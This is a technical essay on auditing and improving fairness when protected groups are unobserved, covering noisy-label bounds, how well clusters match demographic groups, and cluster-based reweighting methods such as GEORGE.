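The bound gives the worst case, and the actual gap may be anywhere below it. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) derives the exact range of gaps consistent with what an auditor knows. The auditor has one dataset with decisions and proxies, such as surnames and postcodes, and another with proxies and real groups, but cannot link the two. If the cluster is the proxy and the model approves half of each cluster, the paper's formula gives a range for the aligned example from 25 points in favour of group A to 25 points in favour of group B.

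Kallus and colleagues also prove that more data of the same kind will not narrow the range. More than one gap fits the data unless, in every cluster, the members all belong to one group or all get the same decision.

If the model's decisions were independent of group within each cluster, equal rates across clusters would mean equal rates across groups, even for badly misaligned clusters. Kallus and his co-authors think this kind of assumption is often unrealistic, since a few proxies are unlikely to capture the whole connection between group and outcome. The assumption looks even harder to defend for pseudo-groups, because a cluster number carries less information than the features it was computed from. For example, two people in the same cluster can have different postcodes, and the model takes postcode as an input.

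Even the best possible guess of each person's group does not avoid the problem. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, construct a population with two equally large groups and one feature that runs from 0 to 1. Everyone below 0.5 belongs to one group, and most people above 0.5 belong to the other. The best guess therefore splits the population at 0.5 and is right for 90% of people. They then adjust the scores so that both guessed groups have the same score distribution. If a lender approved everyone with a score above 0.55, it would approve half of each guessed group, but 60% of one real group and 40% of the other. This 20-point gap is large, yet well within the gap of about 37 points that the total variation bound allows for these guesses.

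### The bound for noisy group labels

The calculation above is a version of a result for data in which the recorded group is sometimes wrong. Suppose a developer enforces a fairness criterion on the recorded groups, such as requiring each group's positive rate to equal the overall rate. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves that each real group then violates the criterion by at most the total variation distance between that group and its recorded version.

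That distance is hard to measure, so they substitute the share of the real group that carries the wrong label. For the aligned clusters, 40 of the 200 people in group B are in the wrong cluster, so the substitute is 20 points, the same as before. But the substitute is valid only if the noisy group is the same size as the real one, which is rarely true of clusters. The larger misaligned cluster contains 175 of the 200 people in group B, so the substitute is 12.5 points. But the cluster also contains 525 people from group A, and the true distance is 75 points. The version with precision and recall covers unequal sizes.

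Wang, Guo and colleagues tested the effect of wrong group labels by moving between 10% and 50% of people in the Adult data to a random wrong group. They used three racial groups and required the model's true positive rate for each group to be at least about as high as its overall rate. With correct labels, the model met the requirement and had an error rate of 14.6%, against 14.5% for a model with no requirement. With wrong labels, the model still met the requirement for the groups as labeled, but its violations for the real groups grew as more people were mislabeled. Results on Taiwanese credit card data followed the same pattern.

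They also propose two methods that protect the real groups by preparing for the worst case. Both satisfied the requirements on average at every noise level, but they made more errors. One method requires an upper limit on how many people in each group have the wrong label. The other requires information about how the noisy groups relate to the real ones, which a small sample with both labels can provide. A developer who has only clusters has neither kind of information. Random mistakes are also probably less harmful than those of k-means, which tends to misplace members of a group who have something in common.

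*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) reports a similar result for balancing itself, where the developer drops or reweights records instead of constraining the model. In a simplified setting with two classes and two subpopulations, the gain in worst-group accuracy shrinks steadily as the subpopulation labels get noisier. When half of these labels are wrong, they carry no information, like the unrelated clusters, and balancing does no better than ordinary training. The theorem assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, so it does not cover misaligned clusters, where balancing can shrink a group's share of the data.

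*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) gives a bound of the same type for a method that learns its own groups during training. The bound limits how far the method can fall short of one that uses the protected attribute, and it depends on how much the learned groups differ from the real ones.

Imperfect proxies can still help, though in some tests the benefit depended heavily on the fairness measure. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) adjusted models to be fair to groups they could observe, then checked the effect on the groups they cared about. One model recommended local businesses, and its share of recommendations was meant to match the true share of positive cases among small, medium and large businesses. The average error was 9.3 points before adjustment. Adjusting for the number of photos users had posted of each business, a rough proxy for size, reduced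 it to 6.6 points, while adjusting for size itself reduced it to 0.3. On Adult, adjusting by gender reduced the corresponding error across racial groups from 3.7 points to 2.2, almost as much as adjusting by race. But when Gupta and colleagues switched the measure on Adult to equal opportunity, the proxies barely helped. They also describe a worst case in which no model can satisfy the fairness constraints for both the proxy groups and the real ones. Enforcing the constraints for the proxy groups can then make the model less accurate and less fair to the real groups than it was without them.

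## Do clusters match demographic groups, and how much does that depend on the clustering?

Balancing clusters reliably helps a real group only if the clusters roughly match it. They may not match it even when the features reveal each person's group. A model trained to predict group can use whichever feature is most informative, but k-means doesn't use group labels, so it tends to divide the data along the directions in which people vary most.

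### A group that is easy to predict but is not a cluster

Suppose a dataset has two equally large groups, A and B, and two independent features. The first feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to group. The second is centred at +1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. Group is easy to predict from the second feature, because guessing A when it is positive and B when it is negative is wrong for only about 4 people in 10,000.

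k-means with two clusters does not find the groups. It looks for the split that leaves the smallest average squared distance between people and their cluster's centre. Before any split, that average is about 101, of which the first feature contributes 100 and the second 1.09. Splitting a bell curve in the middle removes a share of 2/π, or about 64%, of its variance, so a split on the first feature removes almost 64 of the 101. A split by group removes only 1. k-means therefore splits on the first feature, and each cluster ends up half A and half B.

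Standardising gives both features a variance of 1. A split on the first still removes 0.64, but a split by group now removes 1/1.09, or 0.92, because nearly all the variation in the second feature comes from the difference between the groups. k-means then recovers the groups almost perfectly.

| Data | Average before splitting | After a split on the first feature | After a split by group |
|---|---|---|---|
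| Raw | 101.1 | 37.4 | 100.1 |
| Standardised | 2.00 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| Standardised, first feature entered twice | 3.00 | 1.73 | 2.08 |

Standardising does not always solve the problem, as the last row shows. If the first feature is income and the file has separate columns for annual and monthly income, income counts twice and the k-means clusters again fail to match the groups. A single typing error can have the same effect. If one person's second feature is entered as 100 instead of 1 in a file of 10,000 people, the variance of that feature roughly doubles. A split by group then removes only about 0.49 of the standardised total, less than a split on the first feature.

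Medical images give similar results. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, studied six models that turn an X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. They plotted the embeddings along the two directions of greatest spread and saw no clear pattern by sex, race or age. Yet a small neural network trained on the same embeddings predicted sex with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.97, depending on the model, and race with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.80. For sex, AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen woman and a randomly chosen man in the right order, so 0.5 is guesswork.

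Sourget and colleagues also predicted each patient's race from the patients with the most similar embeddings, with an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.62. They did not cluster the embeddings, but k-means and SMOTE also rely on nearness, so clusters would probably match race poorly even though the embeddings contain information about it.

### The choices behind a clustering

The choice of features probably matters most. Abraham, Deepak P and Sundaram (2019), in *Fairness in Clustering with Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, ran k-means on the Adult data using age, education, occupation, working hours and similar features. They left out sex, race, native country, marital status and relationship status. With five clusters, the share of women in a cluster differed from the share in the whole dataset by about 4 percentage points on average, and the typical difference for race was little more than 1 point. Balancing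 clusters like these would do little for women or any racial group.

Clusters varied around this average. The share of women in the most skewed cluster differed from that in the whole dataset by about 24 percentage points. The average weights clusters by size, so this cluster must usually have been small, and balancing would enlarge it. The measure gives only the size of the difference, so we can't tell whether the cluster had a higher or lower share of women than the dataset.

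Abraham and colleagues wanted clusters that mirror the whole population, the opposite of what a developer of pseudo-groups wants. They dropped columns including marital status and relationship status, two of the three features that Zhao and colleagues linked most closely to sex. One value of relationship status is "wife", so keeping those columns would probably make the clusters match sex much better, even with the same people and algorithm.

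A developer can cluster images by their raw pixels, an embedding or a trained classifier's features. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) ran k-means on raw pixels when only some of the images had group labels, and gave each cluster the most common label among its labelled images. The resulting models were less fair than those produced with full group labels, and the gap was larger on two complex image datasets than on simpler ones. The paper interprets the larger gap as a sign that the clusters matched the groups less reliably on those two datasets.

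In *EQPO*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) have a medical model answer each question several times, then use k-means to group the questions by the pattern of right and wrong answers. They report that the clusters remained stable during training and correlated positively with demographic attributes that they had hidden. This is evidence that clusters can pick up demographic groups without demographic labels. But a positive correlation can be weak, and a cluster of hard questions may concern people with an unusual disease instead of people from an under-represented group.

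Distance is hard to define for categories such as occupation. With one column of zeros and ones per category, a nurse is as far from a doctor as from a lorry driver. Standardising these columns gives great weight to rare categories. If 1% of people are pilots, that column has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so being a pilot counts as a difference of about 10 standard deviations. In k-means, separating the pilots from everyone else removes the column's whole variance of 1, more than the 0.92 removed by separating groups A and B. A developer can avoid this by counting the features on which two people differ, but that gives every feature equal weight, even if it is unrelated to any protected attribute.

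The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the scaling. DBSCAN, a common alternative to k-means, finds dense regions by linking people who have at least a minimum number of neighbours within a given distance. The user sets both values. In the unscaled version of the two-feature example, groups A and B form two long parallel bands with a nearly empty strip between them. Given enough people and a suitable distance, DBSCAN would follow each band and recover the groups that k-means misses in the same data.

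But DBSCAN does not assign everyone to a cluster. In the example, people with extreme values of the first feature have few neighbours, so many of them would remain unassigned. Members of a rare group are especially likely to lack neighbours. A developer has to drop the unassigned people, treat them as one more cluster or attach each to the nearest cluster, and each option gives a different balanced dataset.

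Using more clusters usually makes each one purer (higher precision), but each then captures a smaller part of any real group (lower recall). With one cluster per person, every cluster is perfectly pure and balancing changes nothing. When Abraham and colleagues went from 5 clusters to 15, the average difference in the share of women rose from about 4 percentage points to 5.

Population statistics can suggest how many clusters to use. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on predicting where people will go next, uses census proportions to guide k-means towards one cluster per racial category. It acknowledges that the clusters may not align exactly with the true groups. Even if a cluster matches a group's share of the population, it may include people from other groups.

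Finally, k-means depends on its random starting point. Suppose the data consist of three unrelated yes/no features, each evenly divided, and only one of them reveals sex. Splitting on any one feature reduces the squared distances equally, so the starting point determines which of these splits, if any, k-means returns. Abraham and colleagues averaged their results over 100 starting points. Averaging makes their figures more reliable, but a developer who trains one model will usually use a single clustering. Getting the same clusters from every start doesn't prove that they match demographic groups either. In the raw two-feature data, k-means would return nearly the same useless split each time.

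### Chest X-rays: a good match for sex, a poor one for age

Clusters can match a protected attribute closely. In *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography*, Queiroz, Anjos and Berton (2024) used REMEDIS, a model pre-trained on medical images, to compute embeddings of chest X-rays. They reduced each embedding to two numbers with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar images close together, and then clustered the results with DBSCAN. They used 58,662 images from CheXpert, one per patient, and 30,802 from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset.

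In CheXpert, one cluster was 2.2% women and another was 97.9%, though other clusters were evenly mixed. The clusters separated people only weakly by age. Only one of the 15 CheXpert clusters represented people over 80, and only one represented people under 40. In the NIH data, no cluster represented people over 70. The nearly all-male and nearly all-female CheXpert clusters had similar age profiles, so clusters that are a near-perfect proxy for sex can still be useless for distinguishing age groups.

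Queiroz and colleagues then drew equal numbers of images from the clusters to build a subset with 30% of the images. This is undersampling, but it has the same aim as oversampling small clusters. The gap between the shares of men and women was 9.16 percentage points in a random subset of CheXpert and 4.72 in the cluster-balanced subset. In the NIH data, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 0.24. Balancing also made the age distribution in CheXpert more even, but had little effect on age in the NIH data.

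These results cover only the make-up of the data. Queiroz and colleagues did not train a disease classifier on the balanced subsets and test its fairness. The original sex imbalance was also mild, so the experiment does not show how well the procedure would work for a group that makes up 5% of patients.

DBSCAN left about one in four CheXpert images (14,785) unclustered, along with 2,879 NIH images. The researchers had tuned its settings to produce 15 to 25 clusters while leaving few images out. They required at least 120 images per cluster in CheXpert and 40 in the NIH data, so a group with fewer than 120 CheXpert images could not form its own cluster.

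Sourget and colleagues also worked with chest X-rays, but only one of the two teams saw a strong separation by sex in its plots, while the other saw none. The teams used different models and different methods of reducing the embeddings to two dimensions. The plots with the separation used t-SNE, which preserves local similarity, whereas the plots without it showed the directions of greatest spread. A developer without sex labels could not have known which combination of model and method separated the sexes.

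### CLIP: naming the attribute in advance

A developer can also steer the clusters towards a chosen attribute. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, can score how well a sentence describes a photograph. Zhang and Chunara (2024), in *Leveraging CLIP for Inferring Sensitive Information and Improving Model Fairness*, scored each photograph against sentences such as "A photo of a woman" and ran k-means on the scores. The clusters therefore depend only on what CLIP associates with the attribute, not on backgrounds or lighting in general.

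The adjusted Rand index measures how closely the clusters match the true groups. It is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. It is based on how often two partitions agree about a pair of people, meaning that both put the two people together or both put them apart. By this measure, the match varied greatly by attribute.

| Attribute | Adjusted Rand index | Images |
|---|---|---|
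| Gender | 0.66 | Faces |
| Age | 0.26 | Faces |
| Race | 0.19 | Faces |
| Income | 0.03 | Household objects |

With two equal groups and two equal clusters, an index of 0.66 would mean that about 91% of people are in the cluster that matches their group, and 0.19 would mean about 72%. Random assignment would achieve 50%, so the second figure is only about 22 percentage points better than chance.

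Wording also mattered, especially for race. The index for race was 0.19 with "person of color", 0.09 with "Caucasian person" and 0.01 with "White person", perhaps because "white" can also describe a colour in the picture. Combining several phrases raised the index for gender to 0.70 but gave only 0.07 for race. Zhang and Chunara could identify the best wording because their test data included the true groups. With BLIP, a similar model, the index rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for "older person" but fell from 0.19 to 0.14 for "person of color".

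They then trained each classifier by sampling more often from the clusters it was doing badly on, rather than by making the clusters equal in size. On the CelebA hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. On the household objects, where the clusters barely matched income, it rose from 18% to 26%, while a rival method that infers no groups reached 28%. On two of the face tasks, worst-group accuracy changed little whether they used 4, 6, 8 or 10 clusters.

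Zhang and Chunara isolated the effect of match quality by simulating clusters that ranged from random to a perfect match with the demographic groups. Better matches generally brought larger gains in worst-group accuracy. But even random clusters did slightly better than ordinary training, which the researchers attribute to their sampling also balancing the outcome classes. A small improvement after cluster balancing is therefore weak evidence that the clusters match the groups.

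### Tissue slides: measuring the association directly

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) reports how strongly clusters were associated with race, age and sex in a large hospital system. The study covers 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients and 25 organs. It clustered the text of the diagnoses, not the images, to group cases with similar diagnoses. This is not a test of pseudo-groups, but it shows the demographic makeup of ordinary k-means clusters of patient records.

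The measure is Cramér's V:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\ c-1)}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $r$ is the number of clusters, and $c$ is the number of groups. $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts of each group in each cluster depart from those expected if clusters and groups were unrelated. V is 0 if there is no association and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. With two clusters of equal size and equal numbers of women and men, V is the difference between the clusters' shares of women, so V = 0.2 means that one cluster has 60% women and the other 40%.

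Most of the associations were weak. V ranged from 0.04 to 0.22 for race and from 0.04 to 0.31 for age. Chen and colleagues measured the association with sex in the 19 organs that are not sex-specific, and V ranged from 0.03 to 0.24 in all of them except lymph nodes, where it was 0.50. This is probably because surgeons often remove lymph nodes to check for the spread of breast cancer, which mostly affects women, so the diagnosis reflects the patient's sex.

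Nearly all of these associations were statistically significant, including the 0.03 for sex in bone marrow, because the samples were large. Significance is therefore a poor guide to whether a cluster can stand in for a demographic group.

In breast tissue, one cluster was moderately associated with age. In this cluster of fibroadenomas, a type of benign lump, 30% of cases came from patients aged 20 to 34, compared with 10% of all breast cases. The other 70% of the cluster's cases came from older patients.

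Chen and colleagues also trained models to predict the attributes from the slides. For stomach tissue, the AUC for sex was 0.970 overall and 0.968 when they compared only patients in the same diagnosis cluster. Differences between clusters therefore explained almost none of the models' ability to tell women's slides from men's. A classifier trained on such slides could still treat the sexes differently within every cluster.

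### Why the silhouette score cannot identify the right clusters

A developer without group labels cannot rely on silhouette scores, which measure how compact and well separated clusters are, to find clusters that match demographic groups. In the data from Chen and colleagues, the small bowel clusters had the highest silhouette score of any organ, 0.54, but a V for sex of only 0.14. The lymph node clusters had by far the strongest link to sex, with a silhouette score of 0.20. In the Adult data from Abraham and colleagues, five clusters had an average silhouette score of 0.72 but barely differed by race or sex.

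In the two-feature example, splitting the raw data on the first feature gives a silhouette score of about 0.5. The true groups score close to 0, because people in the same group are about as far apart as people in different groups. A developer who chose between the two by silhouette score would therefore reject the true groups.

The silhouette score uses only distances and cluster labels, not protected attributes, so it does not measure whether clusters match demographic groups. Suppose the residents of two towns have the same set of incomes and debts. In one town, most people with low incomes are women, and in the other, most are migrants of both sexes. k-means would return the same clusters and silhouette score for both towns, but the clusters would be a proxy for sex in the first and for migration status in the second.

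The choice of criterion also affects the number of clusters. For small bowel, the score was best with 100 clusters, but a second criterion, which also penalises clusters with similar centres, was best with 15.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

If the silhouette score cannot settle the matter, one might look for general principles that single out the best clustering method. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that three plausible principles conflict. He considers methods that take the distances between points and return a division into clusters, and he states three axioms:

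- **Scale-invariance**: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- **Richness**: every possible division of the points is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency**: if distances within the clusters shrink and distances between clusters grow, the clusters remain the same.

The theorem is that no method satisfies all three. To see why, suppose a method puts everyone in one cluster for some distances and divides the same people into two clusters, $X$ and $Y$, for others. Start from the distances that give one cluster, and shrink those within $X$ and those within $Y$ until each is a tight clump. This only shrinks distances inside the single cluster, so by consistency the method still returns one cluster. Then multiply every distance by a number large enough that the clumps are at least as far apart as $X$ and $Y$ were when the method returned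 two clusters. If the clumps are tight enough, they are still more compact than $X$ and $Y$ were then. By scale-invariance the method must still return one cluster, but by consistency it must return two.

Kleinberg also shows that any two of the axioms are compatible. Single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other, satisfies a different pair of axioms depending on the rule for when to stop merging. k-means violates consistency, and it also violates richness because the user fixes the number of clusters.

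The theorem shows that a developer cannot avoid choosing between methods by demanding all three properties. It does not show that clustering is useless or arbitrary, and it does not rule out clusters that match demographic groups, because the axioms do not refer to any group outside the data. It also does not explain the scaling example. Scale-invariance concerns multiplying all distances by the same number, which does not change the best k-means split. Standardising rescales each feature separately, which changes some distances more than others.

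The conflict also depends on requiring a single division of the data. Consistency is the most disputed axiom, because tightening a cluster can reveal smaller clusters inside it that the method then has to ignore. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) adapt the axioms to methods that return a hierarchy, in which small clusters sit inside larger ones. They prove that infinitely many such methods satisfy all three axioms. A developer who wants pseudo-groups would still have to choose one of these methods and a level of its hierarchy.

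Kuroda and colleagues also prove that all these methods agree on clusters that are sufficiently well separated, but demographic groups may not be. In the raw two-feature data, the centres of groups A and B are 2 units apart, while two people from the same group are typically about 11 units apart.

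## When can clustering help a hidden group?

Groups that overlap in the recorded data may lie further apart in the features that a trained model has learned. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a two-stage method called GEORGE, which is the best case for treating clusters as groups. GEORGE is meant to protect hidden subclasses, which are distinct kinds of record within one outcome class. In the CelebA hair-colour task, for example, blond men are a rare subclass of the blond class.

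1. Train an ordinary classifier and take the values in its last layer before the output as each record's features. Then cluster the records of each outcome class separately.
2. Train a new classifier to make the average loss (a measure of error) as small as possible in whichever cluster has the highest:

$$\min_f\ \max_{c}\ \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of records in cluster $c$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one record. This second stage is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for recorded groups.

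Unlike oversampling, group DRO adds no records. During training it shifts weight towards the cluster with the highest loss, whatever its size, whereas oversampling sets the weights in advance from the cluster sizes. Evidence from group DRO is still relevant to oversampling pseudo-groups, because both methods need clusters that pick out the people for whom the model performs poorly. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried many groupings with both group DRO and resampling, and the same groupings tended to help or harm both.

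Sohoni and colleagues first tried k-means and similar standard methods, but these often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This is a serious fault because the small clusters are often the rare subclasses with the most errors. Their final procedure uses silhouette score to choose the number of clusters per class, from 2 to 10. It then splits each cluster into five and keeps the pieces that score better than before and are not tiny. On some datasets, it instead reduces each record to a single number, its position relative to the first classifier's decision boundary. Clustering on that number roughly separates the records that classifier got right from those it got wrong.

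### Why unequal errors leave a trace

Suppose two subclasses consist entirely of people who repaid. If their features had the same distribution, the model would approve the same share of each. Approval is correct for everyone in both, so the model would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means that their feature distributions differ. The total variation distance between those distributions is at least as large as the accuracy gap.

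Sohoni and colleagues give an example of a class with two equal-sized subclasses, on which a model is 90% and 60% accurate. Splitting the class into two clusters by whether the model was right requires no group labels. The first subclass makes up 60% of the correctly classified records, and the second makes up 80% of the misclassified ones.

The second subclass is much harder to isolate if it is rare. Suppose it makes up 50 of the 1,000 records in its class, and the model misclassifies 20 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. The rare subclass then accounts for 17% of the errors, which is more than three times its 5% share of the class, but most of the misclassified records still belong to the common subclass.

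Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive a formula for models that rely on a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the outcome in the training data without causing it. Sex is a shortcut for hair colour in CelebA. Let $\rho$ be the share of records for which the shortcut points to the right answer, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the model departs from the shortcut. The share of errors that come from the minority, for whom the shortcut is wrong, is then

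$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the minority makes up 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. If $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.1, the minority's share of the errors falls to 32%. Errors identify a hidden group well only when the model is wrong about nearly everyone in the group and almost nobody else.

Even then, the argument shows only that some rule partly separates the two subclasses. A clustering algorithm may not find that rule, as the two-feature example showed for k-means. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports the same problem with large image collections. Supervised models identified a picture's collection with 84% to 87% accuracy, but k-means with the correct number of clusters did little better than chance. In *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), k-means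 on an image generator's internal features also failed to reproduce CLIP's labels for the pictures, and the researchers turned to a hierarchical method.

### Groups with the same features but different outcomes

The argument also assumes that everyone in a subclass has the same outcome. Demographic groups do not meet this condition. For example, some women repay their loans and others default. Suppose a lender records only whether each applicant has a steady income, and its past borrowers were as follows:

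| | Steady income | No steady income |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 of 50 repaid | 5 of 50 repaid |
| Group B | 30 of 50 repaid | 20 of 50 repaid |

A model that approves everyone with a steady income approves half of each group. It is correct for 90 of the 100 people in group A but 60 of the 100 in group B. Despite this 30-point difference in accuracy, no clustering of the features can separate the groups, because the features have the same distribution in both. Every cluster will be half A and half B, apart from chance variation.

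GEORGE partly avoids this problem by clustering each outcome class separately. In effect, it treats group B's repayers and defaulters as two subclasses. Group B makes up 20 of the 25 people who repaid without a steady income and 20 of the 25 who defaulted despite having one. Clustering within each outcome would therefore produce two clusters that are each 80% group B.

Finding these clusters does not help group B, though. If the lender oversampled until all four combinations of income and outcome had 75 records, half of the people with a steady income would have repaid, and so would half of those without one. Income, the only useful feature, would no longer predict repayment. A model trained on these data could do no better than guess, so its accuracy would fall from 90% to 50% for group A and from 60% to 50% for group B. This would close the gap but leave both groups worse off. Group DRO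 on the same four clusters also leads to guessing, since any rule that does better than 50% on one cluster does worse than 50% on another.

No rule based on steady income alone can classify more than 60% of group B correctly. Sohoni and colleagues call this kind of limit inherent hardness. To do better, the lender needs to record something else that predicts repayment in that group.

Rarity can also cause unequal errors, and reweighting can fix these. Sohoni and colleagues describe two classes that each consist of one common and one rare clump of points. The first class has its common clump around (4, 4) and its rare one around (−4, 2); the second has them around (−4, −4) and (4, −2). Ordinary training approaches the boundary where the two coordinates add up to zero, which separates the common clumps as widely as possible but puts both rare clumps on the wrong side. The line on which the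 first coordinate is four times the second classifies all four clumps correctly. As the rare clumps become rarer and all the clumps tighter, accuracy on the worst clump approaches zero with ordinary training and 100% with group DRO on the true subclasses. Clusters can help in such a case because a model that classifies all four clumps correctly exists, but ordinary training does not find it.

### What GEORGE's theorem guarantees

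Sohoni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, estimated subclasses are almost as good as recorded ones. Let $R(f)$ be model $f$'s average loss on its worst true subclass, and let $\hat f$ be the model trained with the estimated subclasses. With high probability,

$$R(\hat f)-\min_f R(f)\ \le\ \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training records and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as much data roughly halves the bound. The rate would be the same if the developer knew everyone's subclass. Apart from technical requirements on the loss and the model, the theorem has three main conditions:

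- In the feature space, each subclass follows its own Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions), and no two are identical.
- The developer has access to that feature space. The algorithm that estimates the Gaussians also needs to know how many there are.
- The developer uses soft assignments, which give each record a weight for every subclass in its class instead of placing it in one cluster.

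For a given subclass, a record's weight is the probability that it belongs to the subclass divided by the subclass's share of the class. If a subclass makes up 5% of the class but 20% of the class members with certain features, everyone in the class with those features gets a weight of 4. Averaging the weighted losses over the class estimates the subclass's average loss without assigning any record to a subclass. This is why the theorem can allow subclasses to overlap.

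The constants hidden in the bound can be large. The proof multiplies errors in the estimated distributions by the largest possible loss and by 3 divided by the smallest subclass's estimated share. If that share is 1%, the second factor is 300. A useful guarantee may therefore require a very large number of records for the small groups that most need it.

The theorem does not cover the version that Sohoni and colleagues tested. They used hard assignments, which had worked better in preliminary experiments, and took features from a trained network without knowing whether they were the right ones. The theorem's conditions also fit loan data poorly, because fields such as occupation are categories and the women who repaid are unlikely to form a single bell-shaped cloud.

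### Better results with better clusters, but not always

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four image tasks. Waterbirds contains photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird 95% of the time. Another task is to separate handwritten digits below five from the rest, with 95% of the eights removed. The other two are to classify hair colour in CelebA and to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. The table gives results for the worst subclass. The Waterbirds figure for true labels is the one Garg and colleagues list.

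| Task | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions (AUC) | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |

The gain on CelebA was small because no cluster isolated blond men, who are 6% of the blond people in the dataset. The cluster that matched them best had a recall of 0.88 but a precision of only 0.14, so about six in seven of its members were women. It must have held more than a third of all the blond faces, and giving it more weight mostly gave more weight to women.

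Sohoni and colleagues then clustered embeddings from BiT, an existing network trained on a very large set of images. The best cluster's precision for blond men rose to 0.93, though recall fell to 0.68. Worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%, nearly as high as with true group labels, but overall accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 95.7% for ordinary training. This is the clearest evidence that good clusters can replace group labels.

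A developer without group labels would probably have missed this improvement. The BiT clusters had lower silhouette scores than the original ones, even on CelebA, so GEORGE's selection rule would have rejected them. Using BiT for every task would not have worked either, because it did worse than the original features on the other three datasets. On the digits, clustering with BiT never put the eights in their own cluster.

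The rise from 40.3% to 53.7% over ordinary training on CelebA also does not show that the clusters had found the men. Sohoni and colleagues ran group DRO with two simpler groupings, the outcome classes themselves and a random division of each class. They acknowledge in an appendix that the original version of GEORGE did poorly on CelebA even compared with these.

On the skin lesion images, accurate clusters did not improve the model. About half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. The clusters identified the benign images without a patch with precision above 0.99 and recall above 0.97, once Sohoni and colleagues had merged the clusters that split this subclass. But group DRO with the true subclass labels brought no clear gain over ordinary training either, so they suspect that the benign images without a patch are inherently hard to classify.

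The clusters were still useful for finding a group on which the model did worse. In 70% of runs, GEORGE found a cluster in which at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster, although nobody had labelled this subclass in advance. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsy cases, so a clinic that relied on the overall figure would have missed more cancers than it expected.

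Accuracy on the worst cluster is an unreliable estimate of accuracy on the worst real group. For the ordinary CelebA model, worst-cluster accuracy was 56.7%, while the worst group's true accuracy was 40.3%, because the many women in the cluster raised the average. With the BiT clusters, the estimate for the same model was too low, at 33.9%. On the digits, the estimate was slightly too low because GEORGE had also found a small cluster of sevens written with a crossbar, on which the model did badly.

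### Giving small clusters more weight

A method by Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, is closer to oversampling. It also trains an ordinary network and clusters its features within each outcome class, using k-means. It then trains a second network in which every record in cluster $k$ has the weight

$$\omega_k=\frac{\text{average loss in cluster } k}{\text{number of records in cluster } k}.$$

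The weight is larger for small clusters and for clusters on which the network performs badly. Seo and colleagues tested these two parts of the weight separately on CelebA hair colour.

| Weighting | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 41.0% |
| By loss only | 57.4% |
| By size only | 76.6% |
| By both | 82.5% |
| Group DRO with true labels | 87.9% |

Weighting by size alone produced most of the improvement. It gives every cluster the same total weight, as random oversampling to equal sizes would. Weighting by loss alone, which resembles group DRO, helped much less. These results are more encouraging for a developer who plans to oversample than GEORGE's own CelebA result.

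Some of the benefit comes from balancing the outcome classes, which requires no clusters. If each class has the same number of clusters, giving clusters equal weight also gives classes equal weight. When Seo and colleagues weighted by class alone, worst-group accuracy on hair colour rose to 53.6%. The other 23 points of the size-only result therefore seem to come from the clusters. Over 26 CelebA tasks, average worst-group accuracy was 36.8% with ordinary training, 58.0% with class weights and 67.8% with the full method, so class weights alone achieved about two-thirds of the average gain.

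The full method of Seo and colleagues had almost the same average as group DRO with true sex labels, which averaged 68.0%. But their method uses group size, which group DRO does not, and they did not test their weights on the true groups. The result therefore does not show that clusters are as good as labels.

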